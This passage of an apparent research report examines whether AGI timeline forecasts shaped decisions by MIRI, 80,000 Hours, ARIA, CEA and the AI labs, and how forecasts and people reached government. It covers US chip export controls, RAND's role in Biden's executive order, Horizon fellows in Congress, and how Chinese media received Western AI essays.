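Some of the people who know most, including Cotra, Davidson and the foundation's donors, did not recognisably take part. Apart from Yudkowsky, nobody spoke as an applicant whom the foundation had rejected or given less than they wanted. Such applicants would be the most likely to know whether staff had ever cited a late date as a reason for refusing funding.

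The only testimony linking the reports to a particular funding decision is Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him about MIRI. No reply explained what the staff had meant. Another participant had heard that the foundation was cautious because academics dismissed MIRI's researchers as cranks and it feared for its own credibility. This is a rumour, but it would explain low funding without any forecast being involved. Internal memos on MIRI's applications from before and after 2020 could distinguish between the two explanations. If the foundation was equally cautious before Cotra wrote her report, the report did not cause that caution.

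## Short timelines as the stated reason for changes of strategy

Open Philanthropy's staff explained their grants years later and partly from memory. Other organisations have published their reasons as they changed course, which avoids hindsight, but they may still have picked reasons that sound good. A researcher therefore has to establish which belief each organisation is citing and check whether it acted on that belief. An organisation that says time is short may be relying on a published forecast, on a new AI model that surprised its staff, or on a change in politics.

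### What the organisations announced

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, concentrated on alignment research for most of its history. MIRI (2024) announced in January that it had changed its strategy in 2023. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it would use public communication to build support for one. Research would continue, but probably as a lower priority.

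MIRI gave two main reasons for changing its strategy. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings since ChatGPT's release than it expected. Its chief executive had attended one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums on AI, which Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. MIRI also said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It therefore cited a capability advance and a political change as well as a belief about how much time remained.

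That belief is only partly a timeline forecast, because it compares how soon AGI will arrive with how long alignment will take. MIRI credits no outside forecaster for the AGI timeline. It reports a poll of most of its own researchers, whose median estimate was nine years and whose mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52 years.

80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered subjects such as global health and factory farming. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would now put its proactive effort into AGI. It would keep its old articles online but produce very little on other subjects.

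80,000 Hours said it changed strategy because AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It acknowledged outside forecasts more openly than most organisations do, crediting the combined prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, Epoch's analysis of the limits to scaling, the views of insiders at AI companies, and a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, whose author was about to join 80,000 Hours.

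One reader strongly objected to the Metaculus forecast because an AI could meet its definition of AGI by passing some coding and knowledge tests, assembling a model car and imitating a person, yet be unable to replace anyone at work. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that it was a mediocre proxy. He said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved, and that the staff primarily used a definition from Google DeepMind. At least one of the four citations therefore illustrated the argument for readers, and the decision did not depend on it.

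ARIA, a British government research agency, changed its plans because of AI's progress. Its Safeguarded AI programme works on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. ARIA had planned to give a single £18 million grant to a new organisation that would do the programme's machine-learning research, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that the grant was meant to develop.

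The £18 million instead went to mathematical tools for checking AI's work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann repeats this reason and adds a political one, that international agreement on the original safety scheme had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community, kept its strategy. Eight days after Bowerman's announcement, Robinson and Howie (2025) recommitted CEA in *Stewardship* to a "principles-first" approach, which promotes a way of thinking about doing good without favouring one cause. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, had already written in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety".

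CEA's leaders knew of the forecasts. Oscar Howie, the chief of staff, replied to Bowerman's post, calling the reduction of AI risk critically important but saying that CEA's approach "remains the same". His reply shows that leaders who had seen the same forecasts, and who agreed that AI mattered, could see no reason to change their plans. Because he gave no date for AGI, it doesn't show that two organisations with identical timelines chose differently. William MacAskill suspected another motive, writing in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that "principles-first" could serve as cover for promoting the movement's traditional mix of causes.

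### The labs' own dates

AI labs also cite short timelines, but they present the forecasts as their own. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI justified the hurry by saying that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Its existing method relied on people judging a model's answers, and would fail once models became too capable for people to supervise. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

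*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and concludes that the company needs safety measures it could introduce at short notice. This timeline affects which research looks useful, but the paper does not say that DeepMind dropped an earlier plan.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and used this forecast to argue for changes in government policy. It recommended government testing of models, stricter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for data centres. It took its description of powerful AI from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

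| Organisation | Earlier plan | New plan | Stated reason | Whose forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Alignment research | Policy and communications | Alignment is too slow; ChatGPT made people receptive | Its own staff's |
| 80,000 Hours | Advice on many problems, with AI ranked first | Nearly all new work on AGI | AGI is plausible by 2030 | Four outside sources |
| ARIA | £18 million for one machine-learning organisation | The same money for mathematical tools | Models beat expectations; later, less hope of international consensus | Its own, based on METR's data |
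| CEA | Promote principles across causes | No change | The principles are broader than any cause | None |
| OpenAI | Human feedback on models' answers | Four-year superalignment project | Superintelligence could come this decade | Its own |
| Google DeepMind | No single earlier plan | Safety measures it can introduce quickly | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Its own |
| Anthropic | No change to its own plan | Asks the government to prepare | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Its own |

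The labs have good reason to trust their own judgement, since they see models before anyone else. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI, so some of the influence may have gone from the labs to the forecasters. Even so, the fact that the labs don't credit outsiders is only weak evidence that outsiders had no effect, because a company that wants to look like the leading authority on AI has little reason to cite an outside blog.

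### Did the belief come before the decision?

MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, when the change of strategy was already under way, so the poll doesn't show what they believed beforehand. Older statements are more useful. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". According to a later funding update, MIRI started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021.

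MIRI therefore made two decisions, with different causes. It cut its main research programme because the research wasn't working, and it did so about two years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT fails a hoop test as the cause of that cut. ChatGPT did come before MIRI's turn to policy in 2023, and MIRI says that until recently it had seen more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. New political openings are a convincing explanation for why MIRI turned to policy next.

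A reply on MIRI's behalf comes unusually close to describing a changed decision. Its author wrote that without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". However, that premise is compatible with more than one plan. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in the announcement itself. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength and expected more from persuading the labs than from regulation in the next one to three years.

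80,000 Hours believed timelines were short before it concentrated on AI in 2025. It had restarted a headhunting service in 2023, and 80,000 Hours (2025) lists a higher chance of transformative AI coming soon among the reasons, along with the organisation's larger network and the growing number of suitable jobs. A new staff member also said the organisation had been discussing the shift to AGI for more than a year. But AI had been its top-ranked problem for nine years, so short timelines can explain the 2025 change but not why it first cared about AI.

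The order of events does not show that the forecasts, rather than the AI models themselves, persuaded the staff at 80,000 Hours. One staff member noted that the Metaculus date had moved from about 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and 80,000 Hours itself cited the speed of recent AI progress.

### Did money and staff follow?

An organisation can announce a change of strategy without acting on it, so its budget and hiring are better evidence of what it believes. MIRI's spending and staffing clearly fit its announced change. MIRI (2025) gave a median budget for 2026 of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of its governance work, and MIRI said it still supported only "a small amount" of in-house alignment work. Its June 2024 newsletter had reported that MIRI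 was "parting ways" with some people, whom a reader took to be researchers working on the theory of intelligent agents.

The size of 80,000 Hours is a misleading measure because the charity was already growing before its change of strategy, from the equivalent of 24 full-time staff in 2022 to 37 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports 50 staff by early 2026, on a slightly different count, but this continued the earlier trend and might have happened without the change.

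The staff did change what they worked on. Only about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and its team planned to raise the share to around 80%. The new video team's first long film was about a forecast scenario, *AI 2027*, and had 5.1 million views by September 2025. Without the scenario, the team would presumably have made a different film about AI.

An organisation would also produce more AI content if it believed AI was important but far away. A belief in short timelines should, more specifically, lead it to favour work that pays off soon. 80,000 Hours has a mixed record on this. It began approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety, and it automated parts of headhunting. But its website still mostly targets the younger part of an audience aged 18 to 45, and it went ahead with a general career guide from a commercial publisher, due more than a year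 after the announcement. It justified the guide by saying that it was almost finished and would bring in new readers.

OpenAI's plan did worst. Both leaders of the superalignment team left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that superintelligence could come within the decade, but the company did not protect the team's resources from competing demands. A researcher who relied on the 2023 announcement would have greatly overestimated the effect of short timelines.

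### What happened when forecasts lengthened

If short timelines caused a decision, longer ones might be expected to reverse it. In late 2025, several forecasters moved their dates later, and 80,000 Hours followed. According to a footnote in 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the page said "AGI by 2030" through January 2026. It now says "within the next decade". The staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but give neither period more than a 50% chance.

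The footnote leaves the size of the change unclear. It is consistent with a 30% chance by 2030 and 40% for the following five years, but also with 10% and 15%, which would be a much weaker reason to devote an organisation to AGI.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) still had the same strategy of focusing on advanced AI, which it expected to do most economically valuable intellectual work "likely by 2040". It said this date was deliberately conservative, to keep the document from going out of date, and should not be read as its current forecast. The same month, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight jobs.

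If an organisation keeps its plan after its AGI forecast moves a few years later, that is only weak evidence that the plan never depended on short timelines. Suppose an organisation that truly acted on short timelines had an 80% chance of keeping its plan after such a delay, because AGI within a decade would still be urgent, while one that used timelines as a pretext had a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.95, or 0.84, so keeping the plan barely counts against the stated reason. Abandoning it would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.2 to 0.05, or 4, in favour of the stated reason.

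MIRI had even less reason to reverse its change of strategy, because a few more years would not have helped much if alignment research was as far behind as MIRI believed. In October 2026, MIRI was still producing policy material, including an updated memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI.

ARIA moved in the opposite direction from the forecasters. When it explained its change of plan in November 2025, Dalrymple spoke of "shorter timelines to societal change". That same month, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later, to 2030. This is good evidence that ARIA was responding to the performance of new models and not to the best-known forecasts.

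One reader proposed a sharper test, in which 80,000 Hours would commit in advance to conditions for reversing its change of strategy. It would return to covering many causes if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader wanted the conditions to be specific and public, to reassure people who work on other problems that the emergency would not become permanent.

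80,000 Hours had already said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. The current version of the announcement still describes this as a plan, and the 2026 strategy gives only a general condition: the organisation's work would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem. This is a reasonable principle, but it is almost useless as a test because the organisation decides for itself when the condition is met.

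The proposed conditions are also flawed, because investment could fall while AI kept improving. Companies could also pass a benchmark without coming close to AGI, as the argument over the Metaculus question showed. A better commitment would depend on the belief that justified the strategy. For example, 80,000 Hours could promise a public review if its staff's median chance of AGI by 2035 fell below 25%. The staff would still be judging whether their own strategy needed review, but outsiders could see if they changed the threshold.

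### Does urgency raise money?

A donor who thinks AGI is five years away has a reason to give now, so an organisation that depends on donations has an incentive to believe, or at least to announce, short timelines. The organisations' statements only partly address this suspicion. 80,000 Hours said in September 2025 that it was "not currently fundraising", so a quick appeal to donors is an unlikely motive, though an organisation still needs to keep its large funders interested between appeals. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, also accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly.

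MIRI openly considered how its new strategy would affect its income. In 2024 it had about two years of reserves and did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would support policy work. It thought the new work might be harder to fund, or easier because the case for it was simpler. At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure all of a $1.6 million matching grant, for a total of about $3.4 million. MIRI's bestselling book on superintelligence had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

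These results show that urgency did not make MIRI rich, but they do not rule out that someone hoped it would. A more convincing argument against a financial motive is that MIRI gave up a type of work its donors had already supported for one they might not support. The labs have far more to gain from forecasting short timelines. A company that tells the government to expect powerful AI within two years, and asks for more electricity for data centres, is also predicting demand for its own product.

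People can cite short timelines to justify keeping a strategy as well as changing it. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders of a new alignment organisation cite timelines of "the next 2-3 years" as one reason to start large and automate heavily. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that slow theoretical work is still worthwhile because future AI systems could finish an incomplete research programme. One commenter asked whether this was motivated reasoning by people who wanted to continue what they were already doing.

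Organisations that don't change strategy seldom announce it, so a collection of announcements makes forecasts look more influential than they are. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) describes organisations of this kind. Conrad, who funds work on alternatives to meat, thinks that grantmakers like him, who know the forecasts well, have mostly done too little to prepare for AGI.

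## People or documents as the channel into government

A forecast can influence a government without any official reading it, if the government hires someone who already believes it. If that person later cites reports, the citations may only reflect what they believed when they were hired. A researcher who compares texts could then credit a document for a decision that resulted from hiring that person.

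### Following people

Researchers test this explanation by tracing careers and money. Career histories show who worked where and when, funding records show who paid, and lists of fellows show who placed an adviser in which office. A network map combines all three, with people or organisations as points and jobs, grants and shared employers as the lines between them.

Researchers often rank the points by centrality, a measure of how well connected each one is. Degree centrality counts a point's lines. Betweenness centrality counts how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others, so it identifies go-betweens. A high score means that someone had many opportunities to pass on a belief, but it is not evidence that they held the belief or persuaded anyone of it.

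The ranking also depends on where the map starts. One that starts from Open Philanthropy's grants will put Open Philanthropy at the centre. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes another funder, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, which indirectly paid staff in Biden's White House science office. The Daily Herald describes a supper club of technology investors and China hawks led by Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who called for an American AGI programme. The club helped draft the law that forced a sale or ban of TikTok. A researcher who maps only one of these networks will probably conclude that it has the most influence in Washington.

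### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the policy to a small group of people, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

Two institutions had proposed such controls beforehand. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended them in a 2021 report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published papers urging America and its allies to tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 several of the people behind these proposals were working for Biden.

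| Person | Earlier role | Role under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Member of the commission; founding director of CSET | Senior White House technology posts, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Co-wrote CSET papers | Brought the departments together behind the controls |
| Ben Buchanan | Led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity | Worked on AI policy and the controls |
| Saif Khan | Co-wrote CSET papers | Helped design the controls |
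| Chris McGuire | Led research at the commission | Joined the administration's technology staff |

Matheny is the best-connected person in this group. He links the commission, CSET, the White House and the research organisation RAND, which he has led since leaving government. But several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls, and Matheny left government four months before they came out. Ranking people by their connections would therefore misidentify the main author of the controls. The ranking may still be useful, because Matheny recruited people. Government records that the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that he hired Buchanan from CSET.

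The order of events favours people as the channel, because they wrote proposals, joined the government and then carried the proposals out. A former Commerce Department official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". What happened to the commission's other recommendations also suggests that its report was not enough by itself. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI, for example, grew far less than the fivefold increase the commission wanted. The comparison with export controls is imperfect, since a president can impose those alone but needs Congress for a budget.

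It is less clear what would have happened without this group. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and in 2020 it extended American rules to goods made abroad with American technology. McGuire himself said that these measures "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls, and Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. A different team would probably have restricted chipmaking equipment too. The ban on AI chips owes more to this group, because the original instructions to staff, during the presidential transition, concerned equipment, and the chip ban extended that plan. One industry analyst called the chip ban one of the biggest surprises in the policy.

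The funding records show less than critics suggest. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its budget. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper also notes that Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, supported the controls. It cites a letter Anthropic wrote in 2025, more than two years after the policy began, so the letter can't show that the company had asked for the policy. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

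### Timelines as a motive

The commission's report and CSET's papers were not timeline forecasts. A forecast could have influenced the controls only if the officials believed that AGI was near and acted on that belief.

Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove Biden's policy of containing China. But it also says that key members of the administration became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. Biden had approved the policy by early 2022. The Wire China reports that at a Christmas party in 2021, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was already asking why America shouldn't also use the rule it was planning for China against Russia. The AGI worries that followed ChatGPT therefore fail a hoop test, because they came too late to have caused the policy.

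A few officials could have held such beliefs earlier, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a summary on a news aggregator, participants in a Situation Room exercise that Sullivan organised in 2022 considered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI. The exercise's results are classified, though, and governments also rehearse events that they consider unlikely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to fear of China reaching AGI first, but that is an outside analyst's interpretation.

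The reasons officials gave at the time do not depend on a date for AGI. In September 2022 Sullivan said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. The administration consistently argued that slower progress in AI would hinder China's military modernisation. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added to the urgency.

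Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military argument "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the controls are really about economic competition. Ball worked for a later administration with different aims, so his account is better evidence of how officials saw the controls in 2025 than of why Biden adopted them. Chhabra's later explanation, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, is that hardware will be America's advantage "for the next several years", but he was speaking for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies.

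Military competition is the best-documented motive for the 2022 decision. Belief in short timelines may have made some planners more eager, but nobody has produced a memo or interview in which a planner gives it as a reason.

### Fellows in Congress

Fellowships are another way into government, besides being hired by a president. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Politico reported on its fellows in October 2023, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Three of them worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another had gone straight from OpenAI to the office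 of Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, refuses money from donors who want particular policies and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. His account doesn't show whether fellows follow these rules. Zwetsloot had also helped launch CSET and briefly worked for OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had supported the first class of fellows with almost $3 million.

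Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's profile. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A person close to Horizon said fellows' opinions vary widely and that some are sceptical of effective altruism and export controls.

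These reports show that people from one funder's network had access to important offices. They don't identify a clause that a fellow wrote or a vote that a fellow changed. Selection is a serious problem, because fellows and offices choose each other. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were leading the Senate's work on AI, so they had good reason to want an AI specialist. To test for an effect, a researcher could compare these three with senators who asked for a fellow and didn't get one, and check whether the two groups' bills diverged after the placements.

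### RAND and the executive order

RAND's part in Biden's October 2023 executive order is better documented. In April 2023, Matheny (2023, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked a Senate subcommittee to have the Pentagon use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs. The order relied on the same law for its reporting rules.

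On 19 September, a second RAND witness suggested security requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The order, signed six weeks later, used the same number, which makes RAND a much stronger candidate than Epoch for the source of the American threshold. Matheny had proposed 10²⁷ "bit operations" in April, a unit that also accounts for the length of the numbers involved. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so RAND's two figures were close.

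But the testimony may not have been the channel. Jeff Alstott had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council, and RAND was in contact with the order's drafters. He could have given them the number, or he could have repeated in public a number they had already chosen, in which case the testimony would only record what people had agreed in private.

Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety, in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Matheny had some reason to impress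 his staff, while the spokesperson of a non-partisan institute had reason to play the work down. Both descriptions are compatible with RAND having written part of the order.

Cruz also exaggerated in claiming that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of the most powerful models, and suggested that the government could hold back any that were not safe enough. By Cruz's own description, the order made companies hand over records and safety evaluations, which is much weaker.

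Critics connect RAND's work to money from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, a grant record from a foundation with the same main donors, lists an April gift of $5.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. It says Open Philanthropy was impressed by his earlier work in government and at CSET. Good Ventures (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny made his proposal to the Senate in the same month as the first gift, so the gift had little time to change his views. The funder seems to have chosen someone whose record it already liked. The money could still have mattered by paying for more staff and research.

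Biden had his own concerns about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said in PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. These concerns could explain why he wanted an order, but not why its threshold was 10²⁶. RAND probably changed some of the order's technical content, but there is much less evidence that Biden would not have signed an order without its involvement.

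Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, and RAND both have a stake in these networks. RAND published the review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, and it takes part in the field that the review covers. Cruz is not neutral either, since his letter presents the order as part of a plan to censor Americans.

### January 2025 as a test

The change of administration in January 2025 offers a natural test, because the officials left while every forecast and policy paper from the Biden years stayed online. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day. In May his administration cancelled a Biden rule on worldwide sales of AI chips, and in August it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced licences for the more powerful H200, a decision Sullivan called "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the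 Trump administration may be right*.

Such a sharp turn would have been surprising if documents alone had driven policy. Suppose it had a 20% chance in that case and an 80% chance if policy depended on officials. The turn would then favour the officials explanation over the documents one by 4 to 1. But it would also have had about an 80% chance if policy depended on the president's party or on business interests, so it doesn't help distinguish those explanations from the officials one.

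The party in power had changed, and so had the interests with access to the president. Before Trump appointed anyone, the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. According to Transformer, Nvidia was one of several technology companies that gave $1 million to his inauguration. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also meeting Trump in person. The H20 decision is especially hard to explain by the change of officials, because Trump's own administration had banned the chip earlier that year. Two analysts told The Wire China that Trump's description of the chip as "obsolete" sounded like Nvidia's private talking points.

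Some evidence helps separate the influence of individual officials from that of their party. David Feith, a Republican whom Trump had appointed to run technology policy at the National Security Council, lost his job in April 2025 after the far-right activist Laura Loomer met the president. The White House later closed his office. The Commerce Department's export bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on controls and licences. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Feith still argues that computing power is China's main weakness in AI and that export controls are needed to exploit it. If he and his staff had kept their jobs, a Republican White House would have had someone to make that case before each decision. But the administration's written plan still called for strict chip controls, so losing the experts seems to have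 affected individual deals more than stated policy.

Interest in AI safety was also falling outside the United States. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, notes that the British "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris by early 2025. France had named that event before Trump took office, so his appointments can't explain the change. Whittlestone lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as reasons. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, puts more weight on rivalry between great powers, which he thinks can sideline even a well-organised community of experts.

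The administration's partial return to AI oversight in 2026 shows that policy can also move without a change of president or party. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested licensing AI models the way regulators approve medicines. An early draft of the June order asked for access to powerful models 90 days before release, which the final version cut to 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked. An AI advance put the subject back on the agenda, but people who disliked regulation still decided how far to go, and CSIS concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach.

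### Briefing legislators directly

Campaigners can also talk to politicians directly, without placing anyone in government or expecting politicians to read a long report. Gladstone AI, for example, held talks with dozens of congressional offices. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 lawmakers since late 2024. By December, more than 100 lawmakers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

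These counts are good evidence of exposure, and the signatures are evidence of what lawmakers were willing to support in public. They are weak evidence of how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded, because a lawmaker who accepts a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried. Signing a campaign statement is also much less politically risky than voting against one's party. Campaigners could measure the effect of briefings fairly easily by inviting a random half of a legislature first, then comparing the two halves' questions and signatures before briefing the rest. A similar test of presidential appointments would be much harder to arrange, because officials would have to be appointed at random.

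People can also use briefings to argue against the forecasts. Huang's meetings with Trump were briefings of a kind, and they probably had more influence than a hundred meetings with backbenchers.

### How people and documents combine

Documents often help people get into government. In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which advised ministers and tested models. Ministers may have judged from the essay that he was right for the job, or they may have known him already. In either case, his influence after June came from the job.

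Some organisations supply both people and documents. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 74 people in its three-month fellowships and alumni who went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. In the same year, its researchers forecast how many AI models would exceed various computing thresholds. If a former fellow joins a regulator and cites that forecast, researchers who count citations will attribute the influence to the paper, while those who map networks will attribute it to the fellowship. The regulator may have needed both, because the fellow knew the paper existed and the paper supplied the number.

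To separate the influence of people from that of documents, a researcher needs cases in which only one is present. If an official with no connection to the network adopts a forecast's unusual details, that is evidence that the document had influence. A policy that follows an official from one department to another, while colleagues with the same papers do nothing, is evidence for the person's influence. A record of the official's views before they read the forecast would be just as useful, because it would show whether the forecast changed anything.

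For the executive order, the most useful record would be the first White House draft with a threshold of 10²⁶. If RAND sent that number in a memo and earlier drafts had a different number, RAND changed the rule. If the number was already in the drafts when RAND's first memo arrived, Alstott's testimony only made it public. Cruz asked RAND in 2024 to explain its role in detail. The public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030.

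## How Western forecasts were received in China

American funders can't place fellows in Chinese ministries, so a Western forecast has to reach Chinese officials as a document or through Chinese experts who have read it. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, even though the first argues that America should stay ahead of China and the second includes a scenario in which China has a democratic revolution.

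### Who read the essays

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 items from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays. Its author, then a fellow at GovAI, looked at how many views each item had, whether it took a position on the essay, and whether it mentioned US–China competition. The article gives no search terms, so readers can't judge how many items the author missed.

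The study includes two essays besides *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published by Dario Amodei in January 2026, describes the dangers of powerful AI and names the Chinese Communist Party as one of them.

| Essay | Chinese items | Estimated readership | Share of items mentioning US–China competition |
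|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | – | 43% |

Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. This is a specialist audience in a country with about 1.1 billion internet users. Some of the interest also had little to do with AI policy. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making high returns.

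About 85% of the items were neutral, taking no position on the essay's content. The study's author describes the overall pattern as sympathetic, but neutral summaries are evidence of exposure, mainly among people who follow technology and finance, rather than agreement. The only state-affiliated coverage came from The Paper, a state media outlet that reported on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and from a state-backed think tank that discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

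### What the Chinese versions left out

Rivalry with China is a central theme of all four essays, yet most of the Chinese items didn't mention it. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a timeline of *AI 2027* with every reference to China removed. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced the Communist Party with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of the same essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

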